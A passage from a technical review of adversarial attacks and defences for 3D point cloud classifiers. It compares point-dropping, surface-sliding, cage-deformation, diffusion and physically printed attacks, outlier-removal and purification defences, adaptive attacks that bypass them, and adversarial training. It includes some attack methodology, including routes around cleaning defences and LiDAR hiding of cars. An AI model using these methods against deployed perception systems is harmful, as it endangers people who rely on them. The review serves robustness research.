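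Removing 200 of 1,024 points this way cut accuracy on ModelNet40 to 44.3% for PointNet, 58.5% for PointNet++ and 64.2% for DGCNN. When Zheng and colleagues removed points at random instead, accuracy stayed between about 87% and 91% for all three networks. Removing 600 points this way brought PointNet's accuracy close to zero, while removing 600 at random left it above 80%.

An attacker could also delete the points that supply the most of PointNet's max-pooled features, but this is less effective, leaving accuracy at 58.1% after 200 deletions. The number of features a point supplies doesn't measure how much those features matter for the classification.

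Some of these successes are debatable because it isn't clear that the classifier made a mistake. The deleted points tend to lie together in a distinctive part of the object, such as the base of a lamp, and Zheng and colleagues note that people also mistook several of the resulting clouds for other objects.

### Smoother surfaces: KNN and GeoA3

Two later attacks use the roughness terms described earlier to avoid stray points. Tsai and colleagues' attack, usually called KNN after "k nearest neighbours", uses the term for neighbour distances, and GeoA3, by Wen and colleagues, uses the one for curvature. GeoA3's objective is

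$$L_t(P') + \beta\,\big(C + 0.1\,H + K\big)$$

where *L*<sub>t</sub> is the loss for the label the attacker wants, *C* and *H* are the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances, and *K* is the curvature term. Unlike Xiang and colleagues' loss, *L*<sub>t</sub> keeps falling after the network has given the wrong label, so the attack continues to make the network more confident.

Wen and colleagues compared GeoA3 with three earlier attacks on PointNet, including KNN and Xiang and colleagues' point-shifting attack. All four attacks succeeded every time, so Wen and colleagues also measured roughness, defined as how far a point's neighbours lie from a flat surface. At the roughest place in each cloud, this averaged 0.177 for Xiang and colleagues' attack, 0.160 for KNN and 0.097 for GeoA3. In 1,500 trials, 128 online participants judged GeoA3's cloud closer to the original than Xiang and colleagues' cloud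 82% of the time.

The curvature term is GeoA3's main novelty, but it contributes less to this smoothness than the Hausdorff distance. Removing the curvature term raised the roughness from 0.097 to 0.106, while removing the Hausdorff distance raised it to 0.159. A few large spikes dominate this measure, and the Hausdorff distance penalises them directly.

### Moving along the surface and deforming complex parts

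SI-Adv, from 2022, hides the change by moving points along the surface. It changes the coordinates at each point so that one axis is perpendicular to the surface, moves the point along the other two axes, and then changes the coordinates back. In effect, it removes the perpendicular part of a shift δ:

$$\delta_{\text{along}} = \delta - \langle \delta, n\rangle\, n$$

where *n* is the direction perpendicular to the surface. On a flat surface the point stays exactly in the surface. On a sphere of radius 0.5, a point that slides 0.05 this way ends up only 0.0025 outside it, a twentieth of the distance it moved.

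*PWAVEP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that HiT-ADV, an attack from 2024, deforms the surface in complex regions where the curvature changes sharply, so that a viewer is less likely to notice. The attack moves selected points and shifts nearby points with them, by an amount that decreases with distance.

In *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2025) ran SI-Adv and HiT-ADV on six classifiers trained on ModelNet40, with access to the weights. The six included PointMLP, which uses simple layers; PCT, a transformer; and Mamba3D, a recent design. Depending on the classifier, SI-Adv succeeded on 96% to 100% of the clouds tested and HiT-ADV on 91% to 100%. Tang and colleagues set every attack to reach its highest possible success rate, however much it had to change the clouds, so these figures don't show which attack needs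 the smaller change.

### Why hidden changes may be jagged

Li and colleagues argue that attackers who want to stay unnoticed should favour changes that vary sharply from one point to the next. They link each point to its nearest neighbours and add up the squared differences between linked points:

$$\sum_{(i,j)} (h_i - h_j)^2$$

Here *h*<sub>i</sub> is the change to one coordinate of point *i*. The sum is small for smooth, low-frequency changes and large for jagged, high-frequency ones. If four points again form a square, with links along its sides, raising all four corners by 0.1 gives a sum of 0. Raising two opposite corners by 0.1 and lowering the other two by the same amount gives 4 × 0.2² = 0.16. The Chamfer distance is 0.02 in both cases.

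Li and colleagues' argument uses a form of the earth mover's distance, which measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. In their version, upward and downward changes at neighbouring points cancel, so jagged changes produce a smaller distance. The ordinary earth mover's distance between two clouds does not cancel changes this way, and in the square it is the same for both changes. The theory is therefore weaker than it looks, though they report that measurements on real datasets support its conclusion.

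### Attacks built to transfer

If jagged changes exploit details of one particular network, they are a poor choice for an attacker who lacks the target's weights. Two attacks therefore favor changes that still work once fine detail is removed. AdvPC, from 2020, uses a point cloud autoencoder. The altered cloud has to fool the surrogate network both directly and after the autoencoder rebuilds it, which discourages changes that the autoencoder would remove. AOF ("attacking on frequency") uses a filter instead. It computes the loss on both the altered cloud and a smoothed copy that keeps only the low frequencies, and lowers both losses together.

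The extra requirement can make an attack slightly less effective on the surrogate itself. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* that AdvPC, with access to the weights, had success rates of 100% on PointNet, 94.6% on DGCNN and 98.5% on PointConv, a convolutional network for points. They attribute the lower rates on the last two to the autoencoder.

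Tang and colleagues deform the whole object instead. Their attack, CageAttack, works in four steps.

1. It places a sphere made of triangles around the object and divides the triangles further where the object is complex or its points are dense.
2. It fits this mesh, called a cage, closely to the object.
3. It expresses each point of the cloud as a weighted average of the cage's corners.
4. It moves the corners to fool the surrogate, and every point follows according to its weights:

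$$p_i' = \sum_j w_{ij}\,(c_j + \Delta c_j), \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

If a corner with a weight of 0.5 moves by 0.1, the point moves by 0.05. Neighbouring points have similar weights, so they move together and the surface stays smooth.

CageAttack succeeded every time against all six classifiers when it had access to their weights. The table shows how often its adversarial point clouds fooled classifiers that were not used to generate them. ScanObjectNN contains real scans, and ShapeNet Part is a subset of ShapeNet.

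| Target | ModelNet40, surrogate PointNet | ModelNet40, surrogate DGCNN | ScanObjectNN, surrogate PointNet | ShapeNet Part, surrogate PointNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | – | 78.0% | – | – |
| PointNet++ | 66.0% | 84.5% | 65.9% | 25.2% |
| DGCNN | 68.6% | – | 68.4% | 24.1% |
| PointMLP | 20.5% | 21.3% | 20.5% | 15.1% |
| PCT | 43.8% | 47.9% | 53.7% | 18.3% |
| Mamba3D | 55.1% | 53.1% | 77.2% | 35.5% |

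Transfer depends at least as much on the target and the dataset as on the attack. PointMLP resisted transferred attacks in every column, and all the rates were much lower on ShapeNet Part. The paper doesn't state whether the rates exclude clouds that the target already misclassified. If those clouds are included, ordinary errors account for part of the rates, perhaps a sizeable part on real scans.

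A smooth deformation doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer to other classifiers. In the same tests, HiT-ADV's ModelNet40 clouds, computed on PointNet, fooled the other five classifiers in only 9% to 17% of attempts. Mani-ADV, an earlier attack that stretches the whole surface, succeeded in 40% to 68%. It did much better than CageAttack on PointMLP and somewhat better on Mamba3D, but it distorted the objects conspicuously. The attacks made changes of different sizes, so these results can't show which would transfer best at the same level of distortion.

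Tang and colleagues put more weight on how natural the altered cloud looks. They showed ten people the output of five attacks for each of 100 objects. Participants chose CageAttack's version as the most plausible 64% of the time, HiT-ADV's 20.7% and Mani-ADV's 9.3%. Because the study measured only which version looked most plausible, the chosen one could still look odd beside the original.

### The diffusion attack of 2025

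Zhao and colleagues use no surrogate classifier, only a diffusion model that already generates 3D shapes. Normally, a compressed description of an object, called a latent, guides the model as it turns noise into a cloud. The attack uses the latent of an object from a different category, so the model pulls a chair, for example, partly towards another shape. At each step, a version of the Chamfer distance that accounts for point density limits how far the cloud drifts. A final adjustment reduces the squared distances between matching points.

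The abstract reports a success rate of about 90%, but the paper's results vary with the test:

- On ModelNet40, a comparison with transfer attacks gives 86% on PointNet++, 87% on CurveNet (a network that follows curves across the surface) and 86% on PointConv.
- Another comparison on ModelNet40 gives 94.2% on PointNet, 95.2% on DGCNN and 94.5% on PointConv.
- On three ShapeNet categories, the rate ranges from 64% for chairs on CurveNet to 93% for benches on the same network.

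The paper's two ModelNet40 comparisons give results for PointConv that differ by more than eight percentage points, and the paper doesn't explain why. Its success rate also counts every altered cloud that the classifier gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong without the alteration. A typical classifier gets around a tenth of the ModelNet40 test set wrong without any alteration.

The changes are also large. The reported Hausdorff distance is 0.074, but the paper's formula squares distances, so the farthest altered point is about 0.27 from the nearest original one. Zhao and colleagues scale their objects to fit a unit cube, so this is more than a quarter of the cube's side. They describe the results as imperceptible but report no test with human viewers. The study also lacks a control showing how often other changes of the same size, such as random noise or a pass through the diffusion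 model without the foreign latent, cause mistakes.

It is also unclear how much access the attack needs. Zhao and colleagues write that it uses no information from the target, and their published loss contains only distances, but they also mention a module that updates the attack through queries. If the attack does query the target, comparing it with attacks that rely only on transfer would be unfair.

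### What a printed object loses

All of the results so far come from attackers who give the classifier a list of coordinates directly. Fooling a scanner requires a physical object, and much of a digital attack can't be reproduced in one.

A physical adversarial object needs a continuous surface. Floating points and clusters have nothing to hold them up, and Xiang and colleagues leave open how added points could be made in the real world. Software that rebuilds a surface from the altered points also introduces errors. In *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022) blame these errors for low success rates and unnatural shapes in earlier physical attacks.

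When an adversarial point cloud is printed as an object and scanned, the scanner samples new points from the object's surface. If an attack only slides points along the original surface, as SI-Adv nearly does, the printed object is almost identical to the original, and so is its scan. Dropping points fails for a similar reason, because the scanner records the missing parts of the surface again unless something blocks its view.

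Measurement errors can also weaken an attack. Xiang and colleagues' attack shifted points by 0.0095 on average, or about 5 millimetres on a chair that fits in a ball one metre across. A sensor with errors of a centimetre would move the points further than that. Random errors tend to cancel out in a classifier's score, so they don't simply erase the attack's effect, but they can easily restore the correct classification if the cloud only just fooled the network. The scan may also show just one side of the object, from an angle and distance the attacker didn't choose.

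### Printing and rescanning

Wen and colleagues changed GeoA3 to address the first two problems. After each step, the new version keeps only the part of a point's movement that is perpendicular to the surface, whereas SI-Adv keeps the part parallel to it. The new version also rewards an even spread of points, so the attack can't succeed just by bunching them up. Wen's team altered clouds of 10,000 points, rebuilt a surface from each, and sampled new points from that surface.

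| Classifier | KNN, after resampling | Modified GeoA3, after resampling |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 14.8% | 19.7% |
| PointNet++ | 6.2% | 11.2% |
| DGCNN | 4.2% | 8.2% |

Rebuilding and resampling the point clouds defeated at least four fifths of these targeted attacks on ModelNet40, before any printing or scanning.

The researchers then printed 15 of the shapes in resin and scanned them, and 11 of the scans (73%) still fooled PointNet. That rate covers only printing and scanning, because all 15 shapes came from attacks that had already survived resampling. If the 15 were typical of those attacks, about one attempt in seven would have worked from start to finish. With so few objects, the true success rate for printing and scanning could be anywhere from about 45% to 90%.

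Miao and colleagues avoid the rebuilding step by altering a mesh directly. A mesh describes a surface as triangles, so it is ready to print, and the attack samples points from it during the optimisation. To keep the shape natural, they penalise changes in Gaussian curvature, which at a corner of the mesh is

$$K(v) = \frac{2\pi - \sum_i \theta_i}{A}$$

Here θ<sub>i</sub> are the angles of the triangles that meet at the corner, and *A* is the surrounding area. On a flat surface the angles add up to a full turn and *K* is 0. At the corner of a cube they add up to three quarters of a turn. Rolling a sheet of paper into a tube leaves *K* at 0, so the attack can bend a surface without penalty but is penalized for dents and spikes.

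The attack is meant to keep lengths along the surface nearly unchanged. Preserving curvature alone can't ensure this, because a flat sheet stretched to twice its size still has zero curvature everywhere. So the attack also needs its two other terms, which penalise long edges and uneven corners.

To prepare for unknown viewpoints, an attacker could average the loss over random rotations and other transformations, as attacks on images do. Miao and colleagues found that some transformations still defeated the attack after such averaging. A good average can hide a few viewpoints from which the attack always fails. Their method searches for a varied set of the most harmful transformations and optimises against those:

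$$\min_{M'} \; \max_{T^* \subset T} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \in T^*}\big[L\big(t(S(M')),\, y^*\big)\big]$$

Here *M*′ is the altered mesh, *S* samples points from it, *T* is the set of possible transformations, and *y*\* is the label the attacker wants. The full objective adds the shape penalties. Miao and colleagues also printed and rescanned objects, and report that these tests confirmed the method's effectiveness.

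In their 2025 physical test of CageAttack, Tang and colleagues went back to rebuilding a surface from altered points. They printed the rebuilt surfaces, scanned them and found that some still fooled PointNet. They don't report how many, so the test shows that such an attack is possible but not how often it works.

### Objects seen by LiDAR

Wen and colleagues suggest that an adversarial cloud could guide a LiDAR spoofer, which would avoid the need for printing, but they did not try this. A spoofer fires its own laser pulses at the sensor, making it record points where nothing exists.

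The best-known experiments with LiDAR attack software that locates cars and other obstacles in a whole street scene, rather than classifiers. In 2019, a team led by Yulong Cao printed objects designed to go undetected by the LiDAR software of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system. In 2020, James Tu and colleagues designed an object to place on a car's roof that hides the car from such software, with a success rate of 80%. They tested it by simulating how the object would appear in recorded scans. Hiding a car in traffic is a different task from getting a scanned chair mislabelled, so the 80% can't be used as the missing success rate for printed objects against classifiers.

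## Do defences that clean the point cloud withstand an attacker who knows of them?

Cleaning defences usually look strong when the attacker ignores the cleaning and computes changes to the point cloud using the classifier alone. DUP-Net, an early defence, gave no protection against an attack that took it into account. PointDP, which uses a diffusion model, kept most of its accuracy against such an attack in a small test by its own developers. The main experiments on PWAVEP and APC, both from 2026, use only attackers who ignore the cleaning.

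### Removing outliers

The simplest cleaning step comes from laser scanning, where stray points appear even without an attacker. Statistical outlier removal computes each point's mean distance *d*<sub>i</sub> to its *k* nearest neighbours and deletes the point if

$$d_i \ge \bar d + \alpha\,\sigma$$

where *d̄* is the average of these distances over the whole cloud and σ is their standard deviation. A common setting is *k* = 2 and α = 1.1.

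Suppose nine points each have a mean distance of 0.05 to their neighbours, and a tenth, which sticks out from the surface, has a mean distance of 0.30. The average and standard deviation of these ten distances are both 0.075, so the limit is about 0.16, and the rule deletes only the tenth point.

The limit depends on the cloud's own distances, so the rule deletes points from clean clouds too. If the distances followed a bell curve, it would delete about 14% of the points. This has little effect on PointNet, which can lose many points without changing its classification.

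Liu and colleagues tested outlier removal with ten neighbours and α = 1 on their 16 distinct categories. Under a ten-step gradient attack, it reduced PointNet's error rate from 74.2% to 16.2%, compared with 37.1% after adversarial training. When the attack moved at most ten points a long way, outlier removal reduced the error rate from 40.9% to 0.5%. It lowered accuracy on clean clouds by 2.6 percentage points.

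### DUP-Net restores the missing points

*DUP-Net* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) added a second step after outlier removal. An upsampler network produces a denser cloud, for example with 2,048 points, that follows the same surface. This is meant to fill gaps and make the cloud's shape more natural.

The table gives PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40. The attacker had the classifier's weights but didn't know about the cleaning.

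| Attack | No defence | Deleting 500 random points | Outlier removal | DUP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 83.0% | 86.5% | 86.3% |
| Shifting points | 0.7% | 64.7% | 81.4% | 84.5% |
| Adding points, Chamfer distance limited | 11.8% | 59.5% | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| Dropping 200 points | 39.1% | 35.1% | 36.8% | 43.7% |

Deleting half the cloud at random worked about as well against added points as removing outliers did. Outlier removal made matters slightly worse against dropped points, because it deleted still more of the object. The upsampler alone did better, at 48.1%.

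How much DUP-Net reduces accuracy on clean clouds also depends on the classifier. *IF-Defense* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2020) reports that DUP-Net cut DGCNN's clean accuracy from 91.5% to 53.5%. DGCNN compares each point with its nearest neighbours, and in the much denser clouds that DUP-Net produces, those neighbours are closer than they were in training.

### Are point clouds easier to defend than images?

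Liu and colleagues concluded from their results that point cloud classifiers are easier to defend than image classifiers. A stray point is often easy to spot and can be removed, but outlier removal has no close equivalent for images, where every pixel has to stay in its place.

*PointDP* (Sun, Nie and colleagues, 2022) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same flexibility, arguing that attackers can change a cloud in so many ways that a practical defence against all of them is hard to design.

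DUP-Net's results give some support to both views. The defence recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost to shifted points but less than a tenth of that lost to dropped points. Liu and colleagues' comparison covered only shifted points, and their attacks did not account for the defence's deletion of points. Their conclusion therefore applies to an attacker who shifts points and doesn't expect them to be cleaned.

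### Getting a gradient through the cleaning

Zhou and colleagues expected outlier removal to be hard to bypass because it blocks the gradient. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (Sun, Koenig and colleagues, 2020) presents a simple iterative attack that gets around this.

1. Run outlier removal on the current cloud and record which points survive.
2. Treat that selection as fixed.
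3. Compute the gradient for the surviving points through the upsampler and the classifier, both of which are ordinary networks.
4. Move those points, then run outlier removal again on the new cloud.

In symbols, with *g* for outlier removal, *p* for the upsampler and *f* for the classifier's loss, the approximation is

$$\nabla_{x_i} f(p(g(x))) \approx m_i\, \nabla_{x_i} f(p(x_{\text{kept}}))$$

where *m*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if point *i* survives and 0 if it doesn't. This ignores the possibility that moving a point changes which points the rule deletes. The attack corrects for that by repeating the selection at every step, much as BPDA does with rounding.

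The table shows PointNet's accuracy as the attacker includes more of the defence in the calculation. The last column gives the average size of the change to the whole cloud.

| Attack computed on | Classifier alone | With upsampler | Full DUP-Net | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.0% | 23.9% | 84.5% | 0.77 |
| Classifier and upsampler | 2.3% | 0.0% | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| Full DUP-Net | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.62 |

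DUP-Net therefore made the attacker change the cloud about twice as much, but it stopped no attacks. Sun and colleagues describe the resulting clouds as noisier than those that fool the upsampler alone, but almost indistinguishable from them by eye.

PGD reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to 5.4% when it could move each coordinate by at most 0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1. The paper calls this attack adaptive in one place and naïve in another, so it isn't clear whether PGD had to take the cleaning into account.

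They also broke GvG-PointNet++, a defence that discards suspicious features instead of points. It divides the object into 128 local regions and predicts the object's centre from each one. If a prediction misses the true centre by more than 0.08, the classifier ignores that region. Its developers had tested it with attacks that only raised the classification loss, and the discarded regions blocked part of the gradient.

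One of the new attacks raises the classification loss and keeps the predicted centres accurate, so that the altered regions stay in use:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = L_{\text{class}} - \beta\, L_{\text{centre}}$$

Here *L*<sub>centre</sub> is the total error of the predicted centres. The other attack does the reverse and raises only *L*<sub>centre</sub>. The defence then discards so many regions that the network can no longer recognise the object.

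| Largest shift per coordinate | Original attack | Centres kept accurate | Centres made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30.6% | 20.1% | 17.9% |
| 0.025 | 21.4% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| 0.05 | 5.4% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.075 | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's abstract reports adaptive attack success rates of 100%. Against GvG-PointNet++, the adaptive attack reaches that rate only at the two larger limits, where the original attack already succeeded most of the time.

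### IF-Defense rebuilds the surface

Wu and colleagues designed IF-Defense for attacks that leave few outliers, such as sliding points along the surface or removing a whole part. After outlier removal, an encoder summarises the cloud in a shape code. A second network, the implicit function, uses this code to estimate the probability that any given location is inside the object. The estimated surface is where this probability is 0.2.

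The first version of the defence turns the surface into a mesh and samples new points from it. This can lose thin parts. In one example, the mesh had no chair legs, and PointNet took the chair for a monitor. The better version keeps the existing points and moves them over 200 steps to lower

$$\sum_i \mathrm{CE}\big(f(z, x_i),\, 0.2\big) \;-\; \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in N(i)} \|x_i - x_j\|\, e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/h^2}$$

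where *z* is the shape code and CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.2. The first term pulls points onto the surface, and the second spreads out points that crowd together. If the surface model has missed a chair leg, the points there get almost no pull and stay where they are. Naderi and Bajić compare the results on a cloud that has lost 200 points: outlier removal leaves it sparse, DUP-Net makes it much denser, and IF-Defense makes it smooth and nearly even.

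When attackers didn't know about IF-Defense, it raised PointNet's accuracy from 8.5% to 87.0% under the KNN attack, from 0% to 80.7% under AdvPC, and from 40.2% to 64.6% when they removed 200 points. Clean accuracy fell from 88.4% to 87.6%. Keeping that drop small required retraining the classifiers on a mixture of clean and restored clouds, because classifiers trained only on clean ones lost up to 5% of their accuracy.

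Wu and colleagues also designed an attack for an attacker who knows of the defence. It pushes the shape code away from its original value and the points off the original surface. Against this attack, four classifiers protected by the better version of IF-Defense kept between 60.1% and 65.9% accuracy.

This test was rather weak, because the attack distorts the estimated surface without taking into account how the classifier labels the result. In *PointDP*, an ordinary PGD attack computed without the cleaning step reduced DGCNN's accuracy behind IF-Defense to 52.9%, compared with 61.8% under the adaptive attack. The two attacks had different limits, but the result suggests that a better informed attacker could lower accuracy further than Wu and colleagues found.

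### Diffusion-based purification

PointDP has the same first author as the attacks on DUP-Net, Jiachen Sun, so an experienced attacker helped to design it. It adds random noise to the cloud and has a diffusion model remove it:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{a}\; x' + \sqrt{1-a}\; \eta$$

where *x*′ is the attacked cloud, η is random noise, and *a* is a number below 1 that sets how much of the original remains. The aim is for the noise to drown the attacker's small changes while leaving the overall shape visible. PointDP runs only the first 10 of the model's 200 noising steps, then reverses them. A shape code guides the reconstruction, but PointDP has to compute this code from the attacked cloud, so it is a possible target itself.

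The reconstruction lowered accuracy on clean clouds by about five percentage points, averaged over six classifiers. Under attacks computed without the defence, the defended classifiers' accuracy ranged from 68.9% to 86.3%. Most of the undefended classifiers scored 0% under the attacks that shift points.

Sun and colleagues then tested attackers who knew about PointDP. Some pushed the shape code away from its correct value. Others computed gradients through the reconstruction, or averaged over its random noise. The gradient attack through the reconstruction, which they consider the strongest, left accuracy between 70.7% and 79.2%.

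These results are much better than DUP-Net's, but they may not show the worst case. The adaptive tests used only 128 clouds, so each figure could be off by seven or eight percentage points. On PointNet, AdvPC without knowledge of the defence left 69.1% accuracy, while the gradient attack that used such knowledge left 78.9% under the same limit. An attacker who knows more should do at least as well, so the gradient attack probably missed some effective changes. Dropping 200 points from each cloud left PointNet's accuracy lower still, at 61.3%.

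PointDP's developers acknowledge that it relies on hidden gradients. They argue that such a defence can still be good if the randomness is complex enough, but they don't rule out a stronger attack.

*PointDP* also reports lower clean accuracy for its own defence than for IF-Defense, but the comparison looks unreliable. For one version of IF-Defense, it gives clean accuracies identical to those of all six undefended classifiers, whereas Wu and colleagues' own results show that IF-Defense lowers clean accuracy.

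### PWAVEP filters the suspicious points

PWAVEP needs no training and no clean clouds. It builds on Li and colleagues' argument that hidden changes tend to be jagged. Smoothing the whole cloud would remove such changes but also blunt real edges, so PWAVEP uses wavelets, which describe coarse and fine variation around each point separately, and changes only a tenth of the cloud.

1. It links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and splits the coordinates into a coarse part and several finer bands.
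2. It computes how strongly the classifier's loss responds to each point's finer bands.
3. It adds a measure of how unusual the point's spacing is. The combined score is

$$S_i = \sum_{s \ge S/2}^{S} \left\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \psi_{s,i}}\right\| + \beta\,(d_i - \bar d)^2$$

4. It marks the top 1% of points for deletion, about 10 out of 1,024.
5. For the next 9%, it sets one fine band to zero, the one to which the loss responds most.
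6. It rebuilds the cloud from the remaining bands and deletes the marked points.

Here ψ<sub>s,i</sub> is point *i*'s value in band *s*, and *S* is the number of bands. PWAVEP has no access to the true label, so it uses the classifier's own prediction in the loss, even when the attack has made that prediction wrong.

The table gives accuracy on ModelNet40. The low-pass filter smooths the whole cloud. Ada3Diff is another diffusion-based defence, which Li and colleagues rebuilt because its code wasn't available.

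| Classifier and attack | No defence | Outlier removal | Low-pass filter | Ada3Diff | PWAVEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, GeoA3 | 0.0% | 62.3% | 70.6% | 64.3% | 80.2% |
| PointNet, HiT-ADV | 5.3% | 59.6% | 60.1% | 63.2% | 66.5% |
| PointNet, SI-Adv | 0.0% | 63.1% | 68.4% | 51.1% | 75.5% |
| DGCNN, GeoA3 | 0.0% | 58.7% | 77.2% | 78.9% | 74.5% |
| DGCNN, HiT-ADV | 1.3% | 64.6% | 63.2% | 65.1% | 77.0% |
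| DGCNN, SI-Adv | 0.2% | 61.8% | 75.7% | 75.7% | 74.5% |

PWAVEP was clearly the best on PointNet, but on DGCNN the simple low-pass filter did slightly better against two of these three attacks. Clean accuracy fell by about 1%. Without access to the classifier's gradients, PWAVEP must estimate them from the classifier's outputs, which lowered accuracy under attack by 5.2 points on average and by as much as 19 points on PointNet++.

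In all of these tests, the attacker had access to the classifier but didn't account for PWAVEP. An attacker who knew about it could try the method that broke DUP-Net. PWAVEP acts as a fixed linear filter once it has chosen its neighbours, points and bands. The attacker could therefore hold those choices constant for one step, compute the gradient through the filter, and then let PWAVEP choose again. They could also avoid jagged changes. CageAttack, for example, bends the whole object smoothly, which leaves little fine variation to filter out, but Li and colleagues didn't test PWAVEP against it.

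### APC learns a counter-shift for each point

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *APC*, train a small network to undo attacks. After outlier removal, it looks at each point, its neighbours and the overall shape, and computes a shift *C*<sub>i</sub> that it adds to the point:

$$\tilde x_i = x'_i + C_i$$

The network learns from pairs of clean and attacked clouds. Its loss penalises wrong labels, distance from the clean cloud, and differences between the classifier's features for the repaired and clean clouds. The classifier doesn't change. APC can move existing points into a gap but can't create new ones.

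Versions of the defence trained on a single attack averaged 86.2% accuracy against that attack on ModelNet40, but only 74.8% against the others. Jung and colleagues therefore trained the final version on KNN, HiT-ADV and point dropping. For the real scans of ScanObjectNN, they replaced the first two with simpler shifting attacks. The table gives averages over eleven attacks on ModelNet40 and seven on scanned objects without background.

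| Classifier and dataset | Clean, no defence | Clean, APC | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, IF-Defense | Attacked, APC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, ModelNet40 | 87.6% | 86.6% | 6.0% | 80.6% | 84.7% |
| PointNet++, ModelNet40 | 89.1% | 87.8% | 41.4% | 82.3% | 84.9% |
| DGCNN, ModelNet40 | 90.1% | 87.4% | 14.6% | 81.4% | 83.4% |
| PointNet, ScanObjectNN | 80.4% | 80.6% | 9.4% | 42.2% | 76.1% |
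| PointNet++, ScanObjectNN | 86.5% | 86.4% | 43.7% | 46.0% | 82.9% |
| DGCNN, ScanObjectNN | 87.4% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 50.6% | 81.9% |

APC's lead over IF-Defense is small on ModelNet40 and large on real scans. With IF-Defense, PointNet's accuracy on the scans is only 43.3% even without an attack, probably because the defence's surface model was trained on complete objects, while the scans have holes. APC is also faster, taking 0.002 seconds per cloud compared with 3.2 for IF-Defense.

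The PointNet++ results are less impressive than they look, because some of the attacks hardly worked on it even without a defence. The undefended model was still 80.9% accurate under the basic point-shifting attack. Wu and colleagues had reduced PointNet++ to 0% accuracy with the same type of attack, even though theirs had to produce a particular wrong label.

An operator can move a trained APC to another classifier without retraining it. An APC trained with PointNet gave DGCNN 81.5% accuracy under attack, about the same as IF-Defense, but one trained with DGCNN or PointNet++ gave PointNet 77.2%, below IF-Defense's 80.6%.

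In these experiments, which Jung and colleagues describe as white-box, the attacker computes the change on the classifier alone, without APC. An attacker who has both could run PGD through them together. APC is an ordinary network with usable gradients, and the outlier removal in front of it is the same step that Sun and colleagues bypassed. DUP-Net's upsampler was also an ordinary network in front of the classifier, and including it in the attack cut accuracy from 23.9% to 0%. Keeping APC's weights secret would help only partly, because its code is public and an attacker could train a similar module as a surrogate.

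## Can training or proof make a point cloud classifier robust?

Adversarial training makes point cloud classifiers more robust, but how much it helps depends on how the network combines its points. Reported accuracy under attack is much higher with newer training methods, but the tests often use weaker attacks than a determined attacker could devise. A classifier that takes a vote over many small parts of the cloud can be proven robust to any attack that changes few enough points.

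### How pooling limits adversarial training

In the study that broke DUP-Net, Sun and colleagues also trained PointNet on ModelNet40 using seven-step PGD attacks that could move each coordinate by up to 0.05, with coordinates ranging from −1 to 1. They then attacked the trained network with 200 steps under the same limit. Its accuracy was 80.5% on clean clouds and 16.1% under attack.

They suspected the max pooling step, so they replaced it and trained the network again.

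| Pooling | Clean | Under 200-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| Sorting, one layer of learned weights (FSPool) | 82.8% | 29.8% |
| Sorting, several learned layers (DeepSym) | 82.7% | 33.6% |

Max pooling passes each feature's gradient to a single point, so the network learns little from the others. Median pooling makes it hard for PGD to raise the loss in a few steps, so the network trains on weak attacks and then fails against longer ones. Sum pooling passes gradients to every point but gives them all the same weight, which makes objects harder to tell apart.

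DeepSym, their own design, sorts each feature's values from highest to lowest, and a small network turns the sorted list into one number. Sorting makes the result independent of the order of the points. In a simplified version with one set of learned weights, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, three points with the values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 give a result of 0.54, while taking the maximum gives 0.7. If an attacker raises the highest value by 0.1, the weighted result rises by 0.05 and the maximum by 0.1. DeepSym itself uses five layers, but it also lets every point contribute.

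Training with 20-step attacks raised DeepSym's accuracy under attack to 47.0%, compared with about 18.5% for max pooling. DeepSym's advantage over max pooling was smaller on DeepSets, another simple network, where training with seven-step attacks gave 26.9% for DeepSym and 21.8% for max pooling.

The ranking reversed under a weaker test, the one-step fast gradient sign method, where PointNet was 77.6% accurate with median pooling, 72.8% with max pooling and 61.4% with DeepSym.

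### Training on several attacks at once

A network trained on shifted points may still fail when an attacker adds or removes points. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed hybrid training in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*. They divided the training clouds in each category equally among three attacks: adding 200 points, removing 300 points, and shifting points with PGD.

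Their benchmark compared this with other defences on eight classifiers and eleven attacks. Nine of the attacks shifted points by up to 0.16 per coordinate, one added 100 points, and one dropped 200. The combined defence in the last row uses outlier removal, hybrid training and ConvONet, the network IF-Defense uses to rebuild the surface.

| Defence | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.06% |
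| Outlier removal | 75.19% |
| IF-Defense | 78.40% |
| Hybrid training | 79.35% |
| Combined defence | 83.45% |

These averages include accuracy on clean clouds. Without it, the combined defence averages 83.1% and the undefended classifiers 65.1%.

The undefended result is high because Ji and colleagues computed all the attacks on a separate PointNet, arguing that real attackers rarely have the target's weights. Xiang and colleagues' point-shifting attack, which always succeeds with full access to the target model, lowered the undefended PointNet's accuracy only from 87.6% to 85.6%. The benchmark therefore measures resistance to attacks transferred from another model.

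Hybrid training worked best on attacks like those in its training data. It raised PointNet's accuracy from 34.3% to 80.2% under PGD, but only from 31.4% to 53.1% under SI-Adv, which slides points along the surface. The overall average for hybrid training may contain an error, because its results for four of the eight classifiers under the KNN and AdvPC attacks are identical to IF-Defense's to two decimal places, which is unlikely for such different defences.

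### Spreading the classes apart

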